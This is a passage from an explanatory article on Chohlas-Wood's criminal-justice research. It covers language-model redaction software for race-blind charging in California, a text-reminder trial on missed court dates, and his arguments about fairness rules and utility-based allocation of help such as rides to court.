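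Language models can also invent or alter text, which would be serious in a criminal case. The software compares the redacted narrative with the original and tries again if too much has changed outside the labels. By default, it allows changes to up to 10% of the characters. A stricter limit rejected harmless edits, such as changing "an" to "a" before a label, but a small change that matters could still pass the 10% limit.

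To test bc2, the researchers filed 819 public records requests and collected 4,879 police reports from 42 states. They measured missed redactions in 1,067 of the longer reports and counted a report as a failure if even one clue remained. bc2 failed on 30.0% of reports before the researchers used the errors they found to improve its instructions, and on 6.7% afterward. The early version often missed abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white female.

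The old rule-based software left at least one name in 95.5% of the same reports. The 97% recall in San Francisco is not comparable, because it measured individual redactions and the team had adapted the software to that city. They made no local adaptations for the national test.

The 6.7% figure is approximate. The researchers used a more capable language model, GPT-5.5, to look for missed clues, then statistically corrected its results using a human reviewer's checks. That reviewer read 103 reports, only 25 of them as long as those in the test. The researchers also used the same reports to improve and measure the software, which probably makes it look better than it is. On the other hand, GPT-5.5 sometimes flagged details that bc2 wasn't meant to hide, such as a person's height.

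The test also exposed a weakness in the law, which requires offices to hide only explicit mentions of race, names and skin colour. The software also hides locations, hair and eye colour. Walia and colleagues estimated how well a model could tell white from non-white arrestees within the same county:

| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Unredacted narrative | 0.82 |
| What remains after the redactions the law requires | 0.70 |
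| What remains after bc2's redactions | 0.63 |
| Basic facts such as the county and alleged offence | 0.53 |

They calculate that the additional redactions remove 43% of the racial information that the law leaves in. The estimates assume that the software makes no mistakes, so real reports will reveal somewhat more about race. Even so, there is a good case for their recommendation that California require prosecutors to hide locations too.

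Better redaction may not stop prosecutors from thinking about race. In a county where most arrestees belong to one disadvantaged group, prosecutors might assume that every suspect belongs to it. Walia and colleagues warn that this could lead them to treat everyone more harshly.

### Uptake and costs

By July 2025 the lab was supplying its software free to 34 of California's 58 counties, according to Poggio. Walia and colleagues got a lower figure from records requests they began early that year. Twenty-nine offices reported using bc2, 17 used something else, five were not complying and seven did not reply. San Francisco, where the pilot had taken place, was one of the five. Los Angeles County missed the deadline by about two months. Katz (2025) told its prosecutors in *Implementation of Race-Blind Charging* that the process would start between 28 February and 3 March.

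Prosecutors used bc2 for blind reviews of at least 119,030 cases in 2025, about half of them in Los Angeles County. In the offices that explained why some reviews failed, the most common reason, in about 3,700 cases, was that the prosecutor already knew about the case or had seen identifying information. The software had missed a racial clue in 1,100 cases.

The paper gives the rate of incomplete redaction reported by offices as 0.7%. That calculation appears to include all 93,091 Los Angeles referrals, although the county gave no breakdown of its failures. Without Los Angeles, the rate is about 1.6%. Both rates include only the errors that prosecutors noticed and reported.

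Blind charging takes staff time and money even when the software is free. Offices using the lab's software have told the lab, anecdotally, that blind charging adds about 20% to the time they spend on a case. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, estimated that compliance would cost $1.4 million a year. GovTech's *Shifting to 'Race-Blind' Prosecutions Can Hinge on County District Attorneys' Technology* reports that $200,000 of this was for software and the rest was for six paralegals and a lawyer. Santa Clara County got the lab's software for free but estimated its costs at $2.0 million in 2024–25 and $4.3 million in 2025–26, including staff time and connecting the software to other systems.

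Woods rejects lack of money as an excuse, because the same offices find the funds to prosecute theft and drug cases. But the legislature had imposed the duty without funding it. On 14 August 2026 the Commission on State Mandates ruled 6–0 that the state must reimburse counties and cities for their costs since 1 July 2023. The ruling covers setting up the process, redacting narratives, conducting blind reviews and keeping the required records. It excludes the full review, which prosecutors already had to do, and any work on exempt crimes.

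### The randomised trial

A randomised controlled trial could answer the question the pilot left open. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko publicly registered a plan for one, *Blind Justice* (2023), and revised it in December 2024. They planned to randomly assign about 49,000 cases at five sites, 34,380 to blind charging and 14,620 to the usual procedure. The main outcome is the gap in charging rates between Black or Hispanic arrestees and everyone else. The researchers also planned to measure the overall charging rate, to see whether blinding makes prosecutors harsher, and the extra time blinding takes.

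To calculate what the trial could detect, the researchers assumed that prosecutors charge Black and Hispanic arrestees 2.75 percentage points more often than white arrestees, and that blind charging removes 90% of that gap. A trial of this size would then detect the effect about 81% of the time. It could easily miss a smaller effect, for instance if blinding removed only half the gap. Finding no significant effect would therefore not prove that blind charging does nothing, especially if the sites had little bias to begin with.

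Walia and colleagues wrote on 15 September 2026 that the trial had recently concluded. No results had appeared by early December, and the public registry still listed the trial as "in development". There were also no statewide figures on charging by race, although Poggio had reported that California's justice department would probably compile its data during 2026.

The researchers built and supply the software they are evaluating, so they have an interest in a good result. Registering the main outcome in advance makes it harder for them to pick out a favourable finding afterwards. Chohlas-Wood told Poggio that the lab does not advocate race-blind charging as a policy, and that a finding of no benefit "would be totally fine with me". In *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind?*, an interview with Arnold Ventures, one of the trial's funders, he said he was more afraid of a well-intentioned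 policy that makes things worse.

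## Fairness judged by consequences: court reminders and the allocation of help

The trial of race-blind charging does not have published results yet, but another of Chohlas-Wood's randomised trials does. It tested whether text messages reminding people of their court dates could keep them out of jail.

When a defendant misses a court date, the judge often issues a *bench warrant*, an order for the person's arrest. The police seldom search for people with these warrants. Usually an officer finds the warrant during an unrelated encounter, such as a traffic stop, and makes the arrest. At the hearing that follows, a judge either releases the defendant or sends them to jail. In Santa Clara County, California, about half of the public defender's clients who got a bench warrant between 2019 and 2021 went to jail within two years of the missed date.

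Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2025) ran the trial with that office, which represents people too poor to hire a lawyer, and reported it in *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates*. Of 5,709 clients, they randomly assigned 2,898 to get reminders before every court date and 2,811 to get none. The clients' charges ranged from supervision violations to felonies. All had a mobile number on file and had never received an automated reminder from the office.

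The texts went out seven days, three days and one day before each court date, in English, Spanish or Vietnamese. In the sample messages published by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, the office gives the client's name, the time and the courtroom's address, and asks for a "YES" to confirm. Clients who had not confirmed by the day before got a sterner text that warned that the judge might issue a warrant and gave their lawyer's phone number.

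| Outcome | No reminders | Reminders | Fall in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant at the first court date | 12.1% | 9.7% | 2.5 (0.9 to 4.1) |
| At least one warrant during the trial | 20.7% | 17.6% | 3.1 (1.1 to 5.1) |
| Jail for a missed date | 6.6% | 5.2% | 1.4 (0.2 to 2.6) |

The reminders reduced jailing by 21% in relative terms, keeping about one person out of jail for every 70 clients. According to the *Science Advances* paper, running them costs about 60 cents per defendant per case, so each jail stay avoided cost roughly $43 in messages. Chohlas-Wood's figure of "just a few cents per case", quoted in NYU Steinhardt's *Text Message Reminders for Court Appearances Reduce Warrants and Pretrial Incarceration*, is too low. At the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, avoiding one stay would require reminding 500 clients at a cost of $300, which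 still looks cheap.

The researchers counted only people whom a judge jailed at a warrant hearing with no new charges, so the figure should reflect jailing for the missed court date alone. One weakness is that they departed from their registered plan, which was to compare two versions of the message. They judged that comparison flawed, abandoned it and instead reported the comparison between messages and no messages, which they had been running at the same time.

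### Other trials, and what a text cannot fix

Earlier trials of text reminders had mixed results. Fishbane and colleagues in New York City and Emanuel and Ho in another large urban court system found big falls in missed dates. Lowenkamp and colleagues and Chivers and Barnes found no significant effect. Nor, quite, did the researchers in rural Shasta County, California, whose working paper is Owens and Sloan's *Can Text Messages Reduce Incarceration in Rural and Vulnerable Populations?* (2022). Chohlas-Wood and colleagues set out the results:

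| Trial | Defendants | Missed date or warrant without reminders | Change with reminders (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emanuel and Ho | 30,870 | 21% | −8.2 |
| Fishbane and colleagues | 20,234 | 37.9% | −9.9 |
| Lowenkamp and colleagues | 10,228 | 13% | −2 (not significant) |
| Owens and Sloan | 1,096 (housed only) | 50% | −6 (not significant) |
| Chivers and Barnes | 946 | 22.5% | +1.8 (not significant) |

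Together, the trials make it likely that reminders get more people to court. The evidence that they reduce jailing is weaker. Emanuel and Ho also looked at jail bookings and found no significant effect, so only the Santa Clara trial supports that claim. Its confidence interval comes close to zero, and the result needs to be replicated elsewhere.

Results vary partly because some texts never reach people. In Shasta County, about 47% of the phone numbers in the court's database were wrong or incomplete. After adjusting for this, Owens and Sloan estimated that a delivered text reduced missed court dates by about 19%, similar to the fall in warrants in Santa Clara. They found no effect among people who were probably homeless, but that group had only 363 members, too few to detect any but a very large effect.

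Better contact lists might therefore prevent more missed hearings than better wording. Route Fifty's *Text reminders for court hearings can help boost justice system efficiency* (2025) reports that Colorado's rate of missed hearings fell 30% after the state began sending reminders in 2022 to everyone who did not opt out. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

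Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say that the best timing for the texts is also still unknown. The behavioural design organisation ideas42 (2025) calls the seven-, three- and one-day schedule "proven", but the Santa Clara trial is evidence only that this schedule works better than sending no texts.

Reminders can help defendants who forget or are confused, but not those who have no phone, can't get time off work or have nobody to mind the children. *Failure to Appear in Court*, a review by Dane County, Wisconsin, lists unstable housing and lack of transport among the causes of missed court dates that researchers have found elsewhere. Even with very effective reminders, most people in jail would still be there, because people jailed for missing court usually stay for a shorter time than others. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that judges could issue fewer warrants.

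### Three rules that can backfire

Text reminders are cheap enough that an office can send them to every client whose number it has. Rides to court cost far more, so someone has to decide who gets them, perhaps using a model that predicts who will miss court. Much of Chohlas-Wood's work on fairness is about how to judge such decisions.

Computer scientists often require a model to obey one of three rules: it must not use race, it must produce favourable decisions at the same rate for every group, or its errors must be equally common in every group. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues argue that each rule can hurt the people it is meant to protect.

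Their argument starts from the purpose of a decision. Screening for type 2 diabetes helps people who have the disease, but it takes time and money from everyone who attends. Drawing on earlier medical research, they consider screening worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1.5%, whatever their race. Their next premise is that risk differs between racial groups, even among people of the same age and weight. If so, making the best decision for each individual will produce unequal screening rates and unequal error rates. Forcing the rates to be equal means making a worse decision for somebody, who may well belong to a minority.

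They tested each rule on national health survey data from 18,000 American adults. A model that did not use race estimated the risk of a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 at 1.15%, too low for screening. The true rate among Asian patients with that score was close to 2%. Overall, the race-blind model denied screening to nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit from it. It also recommended screening that was not worthwhile for about 9% of white patients.

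Equal screening rates cause a similar problem. With the 1.5% cut-off, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients qualify. To equalise the rates, a clinic could screen the riskiest 85% of each group. It would then turn away Asian patients with risks of up to about 2.5% while screening white patients with risks as low as 1%.

With the 1.5% risk cut-off, the clinic misses 1.7% of white patients who have diabetes but fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients who do. It could make both rates 0.7% by screening white patients whose risk is above 0.9% and Asian patients only if theirs is above 2.5%. It would then miss fewer white patients with diabetes but more Asian ones, and every extra white patient it screened would have a risk too low to make screening worthwhile.

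The diabetes case is persuasive partly because a blood test can show who has the disease. A model trained on doctors' diagnoses alone underestimated risk for every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though it used race. Minority patients are less likely to have been diagnosed, so its training records were incomplete. Criminal justice has no equivalent of the blood test. Arrest records depend partly on where the police look, and adding race to a model trained on them could improve its predictions of arrest without improving its predictions of crime.

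Chohlas-Wood and his coauthors do not reject the rules outright. They think comparing error rates is useful in speech recognition, where leading systems made twice as many mistakes with Black speakers, because nobody would expect those speakers to be harder to transcribe. They also accept that race-based medical scores could encourage a belief in innate racial differences. Someone might reasonably reject such scores for that reason, or because they think treating people according to race is wrong in itself. The coauthors prefer *consequentialist fairness*, which judges a decision rule by its outcomes and how people value them. On that view, the three rules are rough guides that should be dropped when they do harm.

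### Choosing a policy by its results

*Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative to fixed fairness rules and applies it to a hypothetical programme of free rides to court in Santa Clara County. Vietnamese clients there tend to live farther from the courthouse than white clients, so their rides cost more. If the programme spent $50,000 a year to maximise court appearances, it would spend $6.86 per white client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client. Spending the same amount per client in both groups would get fewer people to court.

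The method begins by asking people how many appearances they would give up for more equal spending. The authors then write the answer as a *utility function*, a formula that scores every possible policy. In slightly simplified notation, the version for spending is:

**U(π) = E[r(X, π(X), Y)] − Σ λ_g × | E_g[c(X, π(X))] − E[c(X, π(X))] |**

Here π is the policy, X is what the office knows about a client, and Y is whether the client appears in court. The first term is the average value, r, of the results. An office could count an appearance as worth more for clients who often meet the police, because they are more likely to be jailed on an open warrant. The second term is a penalty that adds up (Σ), over all groups g, the gap between average spending (c) on the group and average spending on everyone, multiplied by a weight, λ. If λ is zero, only the first term counts. If it is very large, equal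 spending outweighs almost any loss of benefit.

A computer then looks for the highest-scoring policy that stays within the budget. The search is quick if the office already knows how much a ride helps each kind of client. It took one to two seconds with 1,000 kinds of client, ten groups and five possible forms of help.

To see whether people could state such preferences, Chohlas-Wood and his colleagues surveyed 297 Americans who roughly matched the adult population in sex, age and ethnicity. Respondents chose among five ways of dividing a ride budget in an imaginary jurisdiction where Black clients lived farther from court than white clients. Most were willing to accept fewer court appearances overall to spend more on Black clients. Opinions varied widely within both parties, but the average answer among both Democrats and Republicans was close to equal spending. The researchers see this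 variety as a reason to distrust fixed rules, although in this case a fixed rule of splitting the money equally would have come close to the average preference.

An office starting a new programme will not know how much rides help. It could find out with an ordinary randomised trial, but it would keep giving rides to people who don't benefit until the trial ended. Chohlas-Wood and his co-authors instead use *contextual bandit* algorithms, which update their estimates after each client and shift help towards the people who seem to gain most. One, Thompson sampling, acts on an estimate drawn at random from those that fit the results so far. Another, upper confidence bound, acts on an optimistic estimate, so it keeps trying an option until the results rule out a large benefit.

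They compared the methods in 2,000 simulations, each with 1,000 clients and $5,000 to spend on rides or transit vouchers. Both algorithms did better than random assignment while learning and ended with better policies. A mild preference for equality narrowed the spending gap. The upper confidence bound algorithm spent $2.21 less per Vietnamese client than the $5 average, compared with $3.36 less when the formula had no penalty.

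These clients were real, but their responses to rides were simulated. The $50,000 calculation was also based on the assumption that everyone who gets a ride turns up. Sharing rides fairly matters only if they help people get to court, and the best real evidence is less encouraging. In *Can transportation subsidies reduce failures to appear in criminal court?*, Brough, Freedman and colleagues (2022) studied 468 defendants released from custody in Seattle, some of whom got free public transport. Of those who did, 47% missed their first pretrial hearing, compared with 42% of those who did not. The pandemic cut the trial short, so it could have missed a useful benefit, and a bus pass is less help than a door-to-door car ride. J-PAL's *Lowered Failure to Appear in Criminal Cases Through Free Rideshare Transportation* describes a proposed trial of car rides with about 800 people in Massachusetts.

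### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how the weight λ determines the outcome. Suppose an office has $1,200 to spend on rides to court for two equally sized groups of clients. A ride costs $10 for the nearby group and $50 for the distant group. Each ride adds 0.2 expected appearances, or one for every five rides. For simplicity, the penalty here is λ times the difference in the number of rides the two groups receive, whereas the paper bases it on the gap in average spending.

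| Policy | Nearby rides | Distant rides | Extra appearances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve only the nearby group | 120 | 0 | 24 | 24 − 120λ |
| Equal spending | 60 | 12 | 14.4 | 14.4 − 48λ |
| Equal numbers of rides | 20 | 20 | 8 | 8 |

Giving both groups equal numbers of rides scores higher than serving only the nearby group when 8 is greater than 24 − 120λ, or when λ is above about 0.13. At that threshold, the office is willing to lose one appearance to reduce the difference between the groups by 7.5 rides. If λ is 0.1, serving only the nearby group scores 12, compared with 8 for equal numbers. If λ is 0.2, it scores zero, and equal numbers still score 8.

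Equal spending is never the single best policy. Serving only the nearby group is better when λ is below 16/120 (about 0.13), equal numbers is better when λ is above it, and all three policies tie at exactly that value. So a small change in λ can switch the whole programme from one extreme to the other. This happens because every ride within a group costs the same. In a real county, where clients live at many different distances, a compromise is more likely to be best.

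The table also shows that "equal" is ambiguous. Equal spending gives the nearby group five times as many rides, while providing the same number of rides to each group means spending five times as much on the distant group. Someone has to choose whether to equalise spending or rides before measuring how much people care about that kind of equality.

With the invented prices, equality means giving up 16 of 24 appearances. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found a much smaller loss in a simulation based on Boston's geography. The most efficient policy added 730 appearances and gave about 30% of the rides to Black residents, while a policy that raised their share to 50% added 710. Many people who would hesitate to give up 16 appearances out of 24 would accept losing 20 out of 730, which supports the researchers' view that the right balance depends on how many appearances are lost.

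### Whose preferences, and which rights?

The method does not specify whose preferences should set λ. The survey asked members of the public, but the public defender's clients are the ones who face jail, and the office is accountable for the budget. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues admit that it is difficult to identify the right people to ask. The choice matters because a majority that cared nothing about a distant minority would set λ at zero, and the algorithm would allocate help accordingly. A fixed rule would at least protect the minority from this.

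Measuring preferences is hard too. People may not want to say how much they value racial equality, but researchers can ask them to choose between pairs of realistic policies and infer the weight from their choices. This does not resolve disagreements. If half the public wants λ at zero and half wants it at 0.3, using the average of 0.15 gives the second half everything it wants in the example above. The formula requires a single set of weights, so some political process has to produce one.

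The most serious objection concerns rights. The method rests on the belief of Chohlas-Wood and colleagues that there are no "universal, context-independent constraints on policies". Many people think that some rights are such constraints. A court should not convict an innocent defendant to deter crime, whatever the survey results. An office could rule out any policy that violates a right before the computer starts its search, just as it already rules out policies that exceed the budget. That would be sensible, but the office would be conceding that fairness depends on more than consequences.

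The objection has less force for free rides, since nobody has a right to one and the office can't afford to give one to everybody. It would be much stronger if an agency used the method to decide whom to detain. Even for rides, though, US law sometimes forbids an agency to aim for equality between racial groups, as the authors acknowledge, and they suggest using geography or income instead. In Santa Clara, an office could set a target for distant neighbourhoods, which would help many Vietnamese clients without considering anyone's ethnicity. The target would miss Vietnamese clients who live near the courthouse, but their rides are cheap anyway.

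### Blinding people and blinding models

Chohlas-Wood has built software to hide race from prosecutors and has also argued that hiding race from a model can harm minorities. These positions are compatible, because a prosecutor and a diabetes model use race differently.

Race helps a diabetes model estimate whether a patient has the disease because, in the survey data, people of the same age and weight had different rates of diabetes depending on their race. Researchers can check the estimates against blood tests and correct them if they are too high or too low for one group. A prosecutor, by contrast, has to judge whether the evidence in a case justifies charges. The suspect's race is normally not part of that evidence, and knowing it may bias the prosecutor without their noticing. No later test reveals the correct decision, so a biased prosecutor is much harder to detect and correct than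 a badly calibrated model.

Hiding race therefore removes useful information from the model, but it removes a possible source of bias from the prosecutor's decision. The distinction is sound, but it does not guarantee that blinding prosecutors will help. If a prosecutor uses race to adjust for biased policing, redaction removes useful information there too. By Chohlas-Wood's own standard, race-blind charging has to be justified by its results.

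Patternizr is harder to reconcile with his later argument, because it is a predictive model from which he and Levine withheld suspects' race and gender. A witness's description of a robber's race could help to show whether two robberies had the same culprit, so leaving it out may have made the model less accurate. But the developers trained the model largely on links that investigators had already made, and if race had influenced those links, a model given suspects' race could have learned to repeat the bias. Whether to withhold such information depends on how far users can trust the records behind the model, and crime patterns have no independent check comparable to a blood test.
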